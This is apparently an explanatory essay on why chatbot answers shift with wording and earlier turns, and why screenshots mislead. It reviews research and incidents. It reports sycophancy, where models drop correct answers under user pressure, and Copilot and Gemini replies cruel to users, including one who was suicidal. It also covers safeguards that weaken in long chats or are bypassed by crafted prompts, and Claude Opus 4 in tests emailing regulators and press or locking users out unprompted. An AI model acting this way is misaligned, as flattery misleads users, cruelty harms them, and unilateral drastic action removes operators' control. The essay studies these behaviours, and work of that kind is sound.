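Liu and Chu conclude from these measurements that language models push equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier they trained for comparison tended to pull pictures of the same class together. A difference in scaling weakens this comparison. They scaled the image classifier's states to a length of 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart, but a distance of 70 shows that they did not scale the language models' states in the same way. The distances between the language models' states could grow just because the numbers in later layers are larger. Also, a high upper limit on the change in the answer allows a large change but does not require one.

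Their most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which they ran one version of a prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from another version, and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the correct answer's log probability originally differed between the two versions by an average of 2.49, or a twelvefold difference in probability. Replacing the hidden state three-quarters of the way through the layers reduced this difference to 0.73. The difference shrank in all 11 models. This confirms that, as expected, wording affects the answer through these hidden states, but it doesn't explain why training produced such different states for equivalent prompts.

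### Interactions between words

Qin and colleagues broke the log-odds of the correct answer down into contributions from combinations of words. In their example "He is a green hand", the phrase "green hand" means a beginner, which neither word suggests alone. To isolate the joint effect of two words, they replaced words with a blank token and compared the results:

joint effect = score with both − score with the first only − score with the second only + score with neither

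Larger combinations follow the same pattern with more terms. The effects of all possible combinations add up exactly to the model's log-odds.

One test question asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing the label "Answers" to "ANSWERS" switched the model's choice from dogs, which is correct, to chickens. The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. But the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, so that combination no longer favored the right answer.

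This analysis covered 50 open models and used five templates that differed only in details such as capitals and separators. In individual cases where the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the strongest effects still reversed direction, more than doubled or fell by more than half, but these changes canceled out in the total. A repeated answer is therefore weak evidence that the model reached it in the same way, and another small change might flip it.

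Effects that involved many words were the least stable. Larger models and instruction-tuned models were steadier overall, but mainly because their simpler effects varied less. Some of the instability in the complex effects may come from the calculation itself. Isolating the joint effect of ten words means adding and subtracting 1,024 scores, so small changes in each score can accumulate. The contributions are also defined to add up to the log-odds, whatever the model does internally. They describe precisely how the model's output responds to missing words, but do not prove that it works through these combinations one by one.

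### Paraphrases that imply something else

Sometimes the answer changes because the rewording changed the question's meaning. "Which of these animals lays eggs?" suggests that there is one such animal, while "Which of these animals lay eggs?" suggests several. Someone tidying the grammar of a posted question could easily turn one into the other, and a careful reader might answer the first with one name and the second with a list.

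Templates that researchers treat as equivalent can differ in similar ways. Three of Liu and Chu's 12 templates tell the model to reply with A, B, C or D. Several others only ask it to answer the question, so a full sentence would be a reasonable reply. Liu and Chu scored only the probability of the correct letter as the next token, so Hua and colleagues' objection to rigid scoring also applies to their results. This may help explain why the template affected the scores more than the question did in nine of the 11 models Liu and Chu tested.

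Sadrieh checked a public collection of human-written templates and removed those that changed the task or that a model could not solve without further instructions. One rejected template read, "What is this question asking for? Where is the Eiffel Tower?", and the expected reply was "other location". This kind of filter catches the obvious cases but could miss a template that only suggests a different kind of answer.

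This explanation probably accounts for some of the sensitivity to paraphrases and instructions. It cannot explain why answers flip when "Answers" is changed to "ANSWERS", because that change gives a careful reader no reason to answer differently. A check of the riskiest changes in *Brittlebench* also found that very few had removed something essential.

### Training on many wordings

If models are sensitive because their training included too few ways of asking for the same thing, training them on more wordings should help. Sadrieh tested this on four Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The training data came from 48 datasets, most with several templates each, and the tests used 11 datasets with tasks the models had not been trained on.

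In the two smaller models, training on more templates generally raised accuracy and made answers to the same question more consistent, although each added template tended to help less than the one before. Part of the difficulty was that the templates conflicted with each other. Training adjusts each of a model's parameters up or down in small steps, and for 57% of the parameters in the smallest Llama model, at least one template pushed the value up while another pushed it down. Averaging these adjustments, as standard training does, canceled out about a fifth of their size.

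Sadrieh therefore developed two voting methods. For each parameter, they discard some of the proposed adjustments, find the direction with more total weight, and average only the adjustments in that direction. In the two small models, the methods roughly halved the variance between answers to the same question under different templates. The advantage disappeared in the two 8-billion-parameter models. Sadrieh had trained those with a technique that adjusts only a small set of added parameters, so it is unclear whether model size or the technique was responsible.

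Every model remained considerably sensitive to the choice of template. The gap between the best and worst templates was still 34% of average performance for the larger Llama model and 57% for the smaller one. The main score measured how closely a reply's text matched the reference answer, so differences in form may have contributed to these gaps. The gaps were smaller when Sadrieh only checked which listed answer the model gave the highest probability.

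The best template also varied from question to question. On average, differences in how good the templates were overall did not explain 54% of the spread in scores on individual questions. That share would be zero if each template raised or lowered the log-odds of the right answer by a fixed amount on every question. The drop of 0.8 in the earlier example is therefore better understood as the effect of one format on one question, and the same format could raise the log-odds of the right answer to another question.

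One of Sadrieh's experiments also bears on Liu and Chu's explanation. If distant hidden states cause the sensitivity, training a model to bring them closer should reduce it. Sadrieh trained the two small models to give different wordings of a question similar hidden states and to keep those of different questions apart. The hidden states changed as intended, but the answers became no more consistent, and one model's accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points. Liu and Chu had made two states identical at a single layer, whereas this training only made them point in more similar directions. When two answers are almost equally likely, even a small remaining difference can change which one the model gives.

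## How do earlier turns change the final answer?

The earlier turns of a conversation can add thousands of tokens to what a model reads, while a misspelled word or a new separator changes only a few. The model wrote many of the tokens in those turns itself.

### The model's replies become its input

A language model's only record of a conversation is the text in its context. Each time the user sends a message, the model reads the whole conversation again, including its own earlier replies. Those replies were sampled at random, so two people who send the same three messages may have different contexts by the time the model answers the third. In very long conversations, some products replace the older parts with an automatic summary, a technique called compaction, according to SAN's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense*. The model then reads the summary, including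 any mistakes preserved in it.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an early mistake that stayed in the context. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, was asked for the total calories in a batch of baked goods. The first message left out most of the details, and the model filled the gap by describing four unrelated pastries. It interpreted the user's later messages correctly but kept updating its invented details alongside the real ones. By the end it had lost track of the question and gave the calories for the mini blueberry muffins alone, half of the calculation.

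A role can persist in the same way. If a user starts by asking the model to answer as an overconfident salesman, that request and every reply in the salesman's voice are still in the context ten turns later, when the user asks something else.

### One message or several

To measure the effect of spreading a task over several turns, Laban and colleagues split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces that together held the same information as the original. The instructions covered six tasks: writing Python code, querying a database, calling software functions, solving school math problems, captioning tables and summarizing documents.

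In one of the math problems, the question is how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The split version begins with only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Four more messages give his opponent (his sister), the number he makes an hour, the number he wants, and the rate at which they melt.

A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. The researchers tested 15 models, with ten runs of each instruction, and simulated more than 200,000 conversations. On average, the models scored 39% lower when the information came over several turns than when it came in one message. This is a relative drop, so a score of 90 would fall to about 55.

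The splitting also reworded the instructions, which could have lowered the scores by itself. But when the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a bulleted list, the models kept 95% of their original score, so most of the loss came from spreading the information over turns. In a smaller test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two turns were enough to cause a loss. Neither model did clearly worse on a translation task, where each message added two sentences that the model could translate separately. The trouble seems to arise when a later message changes the whole answer.

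Laban and colleagues also tried repeating the user's information, with these average scores on four of the tasks:

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with every message repeating the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
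| One piece per turn, then a last message repeating all the pieces | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message contains the whole problem, as the single list does, but the scores are 18 and 14 points lower. Someone who copied that final message into a new chat would give the model an easier task than the original user did.

Laban and colleagues think that models answer too early and then rely too heavily on what they have written. In the code and math tasks, scores averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted a full answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This is a correlation, and the problems that lead a model to answer early may also be harder. Answers also tended to get longer from one attempt to the next, as though the model were adding to its earlier assumptions without discarding any.

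### Ability and reliability

A lower average can mean that a model can no longer solve some problems, or that it solves them less dependably. Laban and colleagues separated these with two measures taken over the ten runs of each instruction. Ability, which they call aptitude, is the score at the 90th percentile, so it reflects the best runs. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

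unreliability = 90th percentile score − 10th percentile score

Suppose a model's average on ten problems falls from 90% to 60%. If it now solves six problems in every run and the other four in none, it has lost ability. If it instead solves nine of the problems in six or seven runs out of ten, it can still do all nine but has become unreliable.

The models' results were closer to the second case. Splitting an instruction across several messages lowered ability by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same split instruction typically differed by about 50 points.

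The measures exaggerate this contrast on tasks that a model either passes or fails. With ten runs, a problem that the model solves only twice still counts as fully within its ability, and one that it solves two to eight times gets the maximum unreliability score. Still, the results suggest that many failures at the end of a long exchange would disappear if the user sent the same messages again from the start.

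Lowering the temperature helped much less in split conversations than it did with single messages. For GPT-4o, a temperature of 0 cut unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the instruction came in one message. In split conversations, unreliability was still about 30 points even when the simulated user also ran at temperature 0. One different token in an early reply can change the next message and everything after it.

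These models date from 2025 or earlier. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same kind of test on five models, including two newer ones, and all five still did worse with split instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's score fell by 0.193, while the scores of the newer models, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, fell by 0.164 and 0.137.

### Replaying a conversation with edited replies

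A model may do worse in split conversations because of its own earlier replies, or because the user's fragmentary messages are confusing enough on their own. Li and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded conversations, either whole or with one part changed. They kept all of the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write a new final answer.

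Invented replies to the snowball problem can show what such an edit does. Suppose the model replies to the opening question with "How many snowballs does Jay need?" The user mentions the sister, and the model replies with a guess of 40. When the user says that Jay makes 20 an hour, the model answers 2 hours. The user then gives the target of 60, and the model changes its answer to 3 hours.

The fifth message adds that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes, or 8 an hour. The model starts from its own earlier figure of 3 hours, calculates that 24 snowballs melt in that time, and adds the 1.2 hours Jay needs to replace them, which gives 4.2 hours. This is wrong because snowballs also melt during the extra 1.2 hours. Jay gains only 12 an hour, so he needs 5 hours.

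In a full replay, the model reads the same five messages with "Acknowledged" after each of the first four. It has no earlier figure to adjust, so it is more likely to work out the gain of 12 an hour and answer 5.

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time and had the model write new replies to all the later messages. Replacing the fourth reply in the example removes the figure of 3 hours and could correct the final answer. Replacing the third reply removes only the answer of 2 hours, so the model would probably still reach 3 hours in the next turn and could then make the same mistake. Replacing the opening question about how many snowballs Jay needs would probably change nothing.

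### What the replays found

Across 2,973 conversations, replacing all the earlier replies raised the average score by 0.027, from 0.550 to 0.577. Splitting the instructions had lowered the five models' scores by an average of 0.186, so this recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

The small average gain combines large effects in both directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on function calls but fell by 0.133 on code, presumably because the earlier replies contained useful drafts. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, scored 0.149 lower overall. On the pass-or-fail tasks, 303 of 595 failures became successes, while 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Replacing the earlier replies with "Acknowledged" removes good work along with mistakes, so the average gain doesn't measure how much harm the mistakes did.

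Replacing long replies with one word also makes the context much shorter, which might help on its own. To check this, Li and colleagues took 264 conversations and repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the single word. Both figures are higher than 0.027 because the sample was different, so they should be compared with each other.

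Given this result, length probably doesn't explain most of the gain. It could still explain about half, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.039 to 0.035. A long run of one repeated word is also unusual input for a model and may have effects of its own.

For the single-reply edits, Li and colleagues chose 237 conversations that had gone badly. In the pass-or-fail tasks, this meant the model had solved the problem from one complete message but failed when the information came in pieces. In 63.7% of the 237 conversations, at least one of the single-reply edits improved the final score. In 48.4% of the 157 conversations with pass-or-fail tasks, at least one edit turned the failure into a success.

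Most individual replies mattered much less than those figures suggest. On average, 31.5% of the replacements in a conversation improved the result, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% made it worse. A reply's position in the conversation had little to do with its effect, so a reader couldn't find the harmful turn just by looking near the end.

Chance probably accounts for some of the rescued conversations. Li and colleagues selected failures and tried about six replacements in each conversation. If every replay had only a 10% chance of succeeding regardless of the edit, about 47% of conversations would have at least one success in six attempts. The researchers compared each replay with the original run rather than with a fresh run of the unedited conversation, which would have shown how often the failure disappears without an edit.

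They did run 60 of the edits with the largest effects two more times each at temperature 0. In 71.7% of cases, the edit had the same effect (helping, hurting or doing nothing) in all three runs. That is too consistent for chance to explain everything, but more than a quarter of even the strongest effects were unstable.

Another limit of replays is that the user's messages stay fixed. In the snowball example, the user might never have mentioned the target of 60 if the model hadn't asked how many snowballs Jay needed. When "Acknowledged" replaces that question, the user's recorded message answers a question that nobody asked. A replay can therefore show whether a reply influenced the final answer, given what the user went on to write, but not how the conversation would have gone if the model had replied differently.

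### When the user pushes back

The simulated users in these tests mostly supplied information, whereas real users also object to answers they don't like. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers often measure it by challenging a model's answer and counting how often it changes. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) made this measurement more precise with about 760,000 replays on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

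Each replay contained a question, an answer and one line from the user, followed by a request to answer again. Models sometimes change their answers just because they are asked again, so a matching control left out the user's line and kept everything else. On long arithmetic problems, the rate at which Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answers reached 26% without any pushback.

Most questions were short moral stories, and the model had to judge whether an action was wrong or acceptable. Some of the users' lines stated the opposite of the model's view, while others questioned its answer without proposing another. The table shows how much a mild version of each line raised the share of changed answers, in percentage points.

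| Model | User states the opposite view | User only questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten of the models, how easily a model gave way to a stated opinion barely predicted how easily it gave way to a bare challenge. A post in which a chatbot abandons its answer after "Are you sure?" is therefore weak evidence about what it would do if the user argued for a different answer. The exact wording of a challenge also matters.

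As with changes in formatting, the effect was largest on close calls. Huang and Zhang first asked each model for its verdict on each story 21 times. When at least four of those verdicts went against the majority, a stated opinion moved the answer about 40 points more than when all 21 agreed. But Claude Opus 5's answers didn't move even on close calls.

Even on stories where Claude Sonnet 5 had given the same verdict all 21 times, a user's stated opinion raised the share of changed answers by 17.5 percentage points. In one of these stories, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. The model had called this "acceptable" every time, but it changed its verdict to "wrong" after one line from the user.

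On moral questions, one could argue that the user had a point, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems with known answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation after pushback. It showed its work in 15% of replies in the control and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite challenges, and those reworked replies usually ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones when the user stated the opposite view. In one case, it had correctly traced 54 rounds of a calculation. After the user disagreed, it said it would recalculate, then gave a new, wrong value without showing any calculation.

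Simply counting changed answers would hide the difference between the two models' behavior. Nine of the eleven models ran with little or no reasoning, so the results may not hold when those models reason at length.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, studied pressure that continues over several turns. A language model played a user who sends five messages and adapts to the replies, for example by repeating a request or appealing to personal experience. In their example, a team lead believes a colleague missed a deadline on purpose but has no evidence. The model being tested should sympathize with the team lead's frustration without agreeing that the delay was deliberate just because the team lead insists.

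Another model judged each conversation. The eight models' sycophancy rates ranged from 26.2% of the 390 conversations for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. The most common failure was dropping a well-supported position under pressure, which happened in 33% of conversations on average. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, when only one made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fail in a separate test run, kept that one.

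Of the failures that the judge cited, 94% were in replies after the first. An even spread across the five replies would already put 80% there, and the scenarios add pressure as they go. Still, a test with a single message would miss nearly all of these failures.

When the system prompt told the models to put accuracy first, the rate of sycophantic conversations fell from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Replies also became colder. In a separate set of 110 conversations, Gemini's rate of failing to respond properly to the user's feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Whether a user can talk a chatbot out of its answer may therefore depend on instructions the user never sees.

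### What developers have said about long conversations

Soon after Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, long conversations began causing problems. In a post from its *The new Bing & Edge* series, Microsoft reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into unhelpful replies. Microsoft explained that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes matched the tone of the user's messages, as Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior* recounts.

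Microsoft responded by limiting chats to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, according to another post in its *The new Bing & Edge* series. A question and its reply counted as one turn. After each session, the user had to clear the context and start again. Microsoft soon raised the session limit to 6 turns and said it intended to raise it further.

Long conversations can also weaken a model's safety training. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". In its example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a crisis hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

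OpenAI has since changed both the models and the way ChatGPT selects them. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* set out a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explaining that the system chooses a model separately for each message. The replies in a single conversation may therefore come from different models.

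The following month, OpenAI updated its default model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the update led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI also reported that the new model was more than 95% reliable in longer, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

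A further update in 2026 trained ChatGPT to notice when earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in tests about suicide and self-harm and by 16% in tests about harming others. OpenAI designed these tests around difficult cases, so they don't measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. The percentages also don't show how often it still fails in the difficult cases, since a 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

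## What does a screenshot of the last turn leave out?

A screenshot might show a user asking a chatbot, "What should I do when the guests arrive?" and the model replying, "Lock the doors behind them. Nobody leaves until I say so." The same screenshot could have come from a conversation in which the user wanted help with a dinner party and the model had just suggested a menu, or from one that began with the user asking the model to play the villain in a murder mystery and stay in character.

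A screenshot of the last question and reply would look identical in both cases. The reply is a disturbing failure if it comes straight after a menu, but it is what the user asked for if it follows the villain instruction. Experiments show that earlier turns can change a final answer a great deal, so someone who sees only the last exchange has to judge which kind of conversation it came from.

### The odds of a hidden set-up

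Here, a set-up is anything outside the screenshot that makes an alarming reply much more likely, such as an earlier turn, a stored memory, a file or a system prompt. Suppose 5% of chats contain a set-up for a certain alarming reply, and the reply occurs in 1 of every 2 chats with the set-up and 1 of every 2,000 without it.

Out of 200,000 chats, 10,000 would have the set-up, and 5,000 of those would produce the reply. The other 190,000 would produce it only 95 times. Among all the chats with the alarming reply, those with a set-up would outnumber the clean ones by 5,000 to 95, or about 53 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result directly:

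odds of a set-up, given the reply = (share of chats with a set-up ÷ share without) × (failure rate with a set-up ÷ failure rate without)

= (0.05 ÷ 0.95) × (0.5 ÷ 0.0005) ≈ 53

Set-ups are uncommon in this example, but the reply is so much rarer without one that a set-up is still the likelier explanation. Other assumptions give very different odds:

| Assumptions | Odds of a set-up, given the reply |
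|---|---|
| As above | About 53 to 1 |
| Only 1 chat in 1,000 has a set-up | About 1 to 1 |
| The reply occurs in 1 of 20 clean chats | About 1 to 2 |
| As above, but the full transcript shows no set-up, and transcripts reveal 9 of 10 set-ups | About 5 to 1 |

The odds that a screenshot leaves out a set-up depend heavily on how rare the failure is in clean chats. If a model miscounts the letters in a word once in every 20 clean chats, a screenshot of a miscount gives little reason to suspect a set-up. Suspicion makes more sense when the reply is a threat that almost nobody else has seen.

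The calculation also assumes that every alarming reply is equally likely to be posted. People who are shocked by a reply may be more likely to post it than people who asked for it. If they were ten times as likely, the odds that a posted reply had been asked for would fall from 53 to 1 to about 5 to 1. But someone who wants attention may create a set-up and then crop it out.

Even if a set-up very likely caused the failure, the poster was not necessarily dishonest. The set-up may be an instruction that the user wrote months ago and forgot, or one that the developer wrote and the user never saw. A failure after a set-up may also matter if ordinary users could face the same situation.

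### Copilot and the disputed prompts

In February 2024, users of Microsoft's chatbot Copilot posted conversations in which it gave cruel replies. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) describes one from Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver. Fraser had asked whether he should "end it all". Copilot replied that he had a lot to live for, but took this back in the same message and ended with a devil emoji. In a second screenshot, according to Quartz, Copilot wrote that it had been joking and cared about him, then reversed itself again.

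Microsoft investigated examples on social media and blamed "a small number of prompts that were intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems". It added that people would not see this behavior when using the service as intended. Fraser disputed this, saying there had been nothing "particularly sneaky or tricky" about his approach.

The question in the screenshot gives Fraser some support, because a person in crisis might well send it and it contains no obvious trick. If crafted text caused the reply, that text was probably elsewhere in the context. Microsoft's statement did not identify any such text or single out Fraser's chat, so readers could not check the claim against his case.

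The intention behind a prompt can be unclear even when the whole prompt is visible. Another user, on Reddit, told Copilot that they had post-traumatic stress disorder and that emojis would cause them "extreme pain". Copilot used an emoji, apologized, and did it three more times before writing that it did not care whether the user lived or died. The request could be sincere or a test of what the chatbot does after breaking a rule, and the model receives the same text in either case.

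In the posted exchange, the final remark follows several lines in which Copilot had already ignored the request. Quoted alone, it looks like sudden hostility. The earlier lines may have made further cruelty more likely, although Davalos and Bass do not report testing this.

Screenshots also leave out attempts the poster discarded. If a reply occurs 1% of the time, someone who asks 50 times in separate chats has about a 40% chance of getting it at least once, and the screenshot would look the same as one taken on the first try. Nothing in the reports suggests that Fraser did this, but they don't give the number of attempts for any posted example, so nobody could estimate a failure rate from the examples.

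### Gemini's public transcript

A case from November 2024 is much better documented. Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about older adults. According to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini AI tells the user to die*, the conversation was about 20 prompts long. Vice describes the last prompt as a true-or-false question about grandparents who head households with children. Gemini replied that Reddy was "a burden on society" and asked him to die. CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* quotes the full reply.

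The student's sister posted screenshots on Reddit with a working link to the conversation, according to Information Age's *'Please die', Google's AI abuses grad student*. *Incident 845* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harmful AI events, also records the link. Anyone could therefore read the earlier turns, in which Vice found only a student trying to get his homework done.

The transcript made an ordinary role-play set-up much less likely, but it did not establish what caused the reply. MSPoweruser's *Shocking Google Gemini response tells user to die* lists several theories that circulated at the time. One was that a malicious instruction had entered through a Gem, a version of Gemini that a user customizes with standing instructions. Others were that Gemini had read something in a connected document or that someone had edited the conversation, although MSPoweruser thought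 it looked genuine. Reddy told CBS News that he had done nothing to provoke the reply, and Google did not answer CBS's specific questions about whether a user could manipulate Gemini into producing a similar one.

Google called the message an example of the "non-sensical" responses that language models sometimes give. Niusha Shafiabady, a computer scientist at the Australian Catholic University, suggested to Information Age that Gemini had failed to answer the question and had instead produced text based on the conversation's negative theme. That is plausible, since the homework dealt with the difficulties of old age. But many students must have asked about similar subjects without receiving a threat, so the theme alone cannot explain the message.

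Even a complete record of the context would not have shown how likely the final reply was, because it contains only one of the replies the model could have given. If the same 20 prompts and replies led to a threat in 30% of reruns, something in the conversation would be responsible. If a threat appeared only once in a million reruns, it would be mostly bad luck. The transcript would look the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires rerunning the conversation many times.

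Google was in the best position to run those replays because it could see the hidden parts of the context. It told Information Age that the reply appeared to be "an isolated incident, specific to this conversation", which fits either explanation. Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* reports that Google also said it was working to disable further sharing and continuation of the chat while it investigated. This protected other users from the message but made the case harder for outsiders to study.

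### Claude Opus 4's test instructions

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the missing context was a set of test conditions. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at the company, posted on X that if the model thought a user was doing something extremely immoral, such as faking data in a drug trial, it would use command-line tools to contact the press or regulators, or try to lock the user out of their systems. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities* describes developers' angry response. One, the co-founder of an AI monitoring company, vowed never to give the model access to his computer.

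The post mentioned the tools but not the instructions the model had received. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's tests, describes those instructions. In the published example, the model worked as an assistant at a simulated pharmaceutical company and had a tool for sending email. Its system prompt told it to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even where this conflicted with normal procedures.

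A simulated user then asked a simple question only loosely related to the fraud. The model investigated, found evidence that the company had falsified its data, and emailed a summary to regulators and a news organization before the user could intervene. None of the people, data or emails were real.

Bowman deleted the first post because people were taking it out of context. The replacement mentioned the prompting style and unlimited access to tools, and a further post added that the behavior was "not possible in normal usage". VentureBeat corrected its article, which had first called the behavior a feature.

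The omitted conditions change the claim a great deal, but part of it still holds. In his replacement post, Bowman called the prompting style "unusual but not super exotic", and a business could plausibly tell an AI assistant to show initiative and integrity. Anthropic advised users to be careful with such instructions in situations that might look ethically questionable, because the model could act on incomplete or misleading information. A fair summary is that Claude Opus 4 sometimes reported apparent crimes in tests where it had powerful tools and was urged to act on its values.

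The system card also describes 414 automated test conversations, in which Anthropic used software to look for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. The software found them in 58 conversations with Claude Opus 4, or 14%, compared with 45 for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4. The 14% figure would be easy to misread without this context.

The 14% figure comes from tests in which another AI system played the user and searched for bad behavior, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary chats would end in such an action. The AI playing the user could write its own system prompts, invent tools, begin the model's replies for it, and rewind a conversation to try a different approach. Anthropic notes that the absolute scores from these tests depend on a largely arbitrary choice of instructions, and that comparisons between models are more informative.

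### ChatGPT's farewells and stored memory

In the "fake goodbye" trend of fall 2026, the important context was outside the conversation. People told ChatGPT that they were about to delete the app and posted its answer. The News International's *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026) reports that one repost on X had more than 14 million views. ChatGPT often replied with a long, personal farewell that mentioned dates, events and shared habits.

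One widely shared reply mentioned a user's pregnancy, her newborn's sleep logs, research on baby bottles and trouble at work. It ended with a promise to wait in case she ever came back, followed by "Love you, friend." Some viewers found this funny, while others were uneasy that an app seemed to be competing with a baby for its mother's attention.

Those details came from what ChatGPT had kept from months of earlier chats, not from the visible prompt. The same message sent from a new account would probably get a much plainer goodbye, but that would not show that the original was fake. The tone may also have depended on the history. One commenter observed that the chatbot talked exactly like the user, as one would expect if its stored material included many of her own words.

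The News International points out that nobody asked for the affectionate last line. The visible message contains no such request, but it announces a departure, which invites a farewell, and the stored history gave ChatGPT plenty of material for a sentimental reply. The screenshots are good evidence that the product could produce such replies for people with long histories, but poor evidence of what it would tell a new user.

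Memory is one of several ways text from outside a conversation can affect a reply. The villain instruction from the dinner party example would fit easily into ChatGPT's custom instructions, which can contain up to 1,500 characters on a free account and 5,000 on most paid ones, according to OpenAI. Users can also group chats into projects that have their own instructions, and OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* says these override the custom instructions. A screenshot of the entire conversation could miss all of this.

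Gemini has a similar store called Personal context. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* suggests saving notes such as "Remember that I don't own a car." With that note saved, Gemini might sensibly recommend walking or taking a bus where it would otherwise recommend driving. Someone who can't see the note could mistake that answer for a reasoning error.

ChatGPT users can look for signs that memory influenced a reply. Below the reply, the app may list the past chats, saved memories, instructions or files that contributed to it, but OpenAI warns that the list may not be complete. A more direct method is to use temporary chats, which can use or leave out existing memories and custom instructions. If a failure appears repeatedly in temporary chats that use them but never in those that don't, something in the stored material is probably responsible. Only the original poster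 can make this comparison, because nobody else has the same history.

### Forged screenshots

Some screenshots are forged. MakeUseOf estimates that changing what a chatbot appears to have written takes five minutes and basic Photoshop skills, and shows a real and a fake ChatGPT conversation side by side. Mismatched fonts and misplaced buttons can expose a forgery, but a forger can avoid them by editing the web page's text in a browser before taking the screenshot. MakeUseOf recommends running the same query, but a different answer is weak evidence of forgery because genuine replies also vary. A link to the conversation on the chatbot company's website is much harder to fake, although it can still leave out a set-up.

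### What share links include

The three main chatbots differ in what their share links include. The table is based on the current help pages from OpenAI and Google, and on Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats* and *Public links for shared chats*.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | Whole conversation or a single response | All messages up to the moment of sharing | Whole chat or one prompt and its response |
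| Attached material | Images and files can appear | Attached files do not appear | Uploaded images appear |
| Instructions from outside the chat | Custom instructions do not appear | Not mentioned | A Gem's instructions appear only if the sharer includes them |
| Can a viewer continue the chat? | Yes, as a copy in their own account | No | Yes, except for chats with Gems |

ChatGPT's links also leave out the list of memories, and Anthropic's two help pages do not mention memory. A link from any of the three products may therefore not show everything the model read.

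Missing files can matter as much as missing instructions. If a user uploads a report and Claude's summary of it contains an absurd claim, Claude may have faithfully repeated the report or made the claim up. Someone viewing the shared chat can't tell which happened, because they see the request and the summary but not the report. Claude's shared links also hide the raw data from connected tools, such as a calendar or a database.

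Continuing a shared chat is an imperfect way to test a failure because the viewer's new message comes after the failed reply, which may influence what follows. The continued chat also runs in the viewer's account, probably with the viewer's memories and instructions in place of the poster's. A proper replay would stop just before the failed reply and have the model answer the last prompt again.

Links can also disappear. Google deletes Gemini's public links after six months by default, and users of all three products can remove their links at any time. Someone who wants to preserve evidence of a failure should save the text of the conversation as well as the link.

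A fuller report would describe the rest of the context in words. The poster can give the date and the model's name, including any reasoning setting, and say whether the conversation was new or a continuation. They can copy out any custom or project instructions, describe the attached files, and note whether memory was on. The number of attempts, including those that gave a normal answer, is just as important. A report on an API test should also include the complete system prompt and a list of the tools. Those details would have prevented much of the confusion about Claude Opus 4.

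### Bug bounties and other reports

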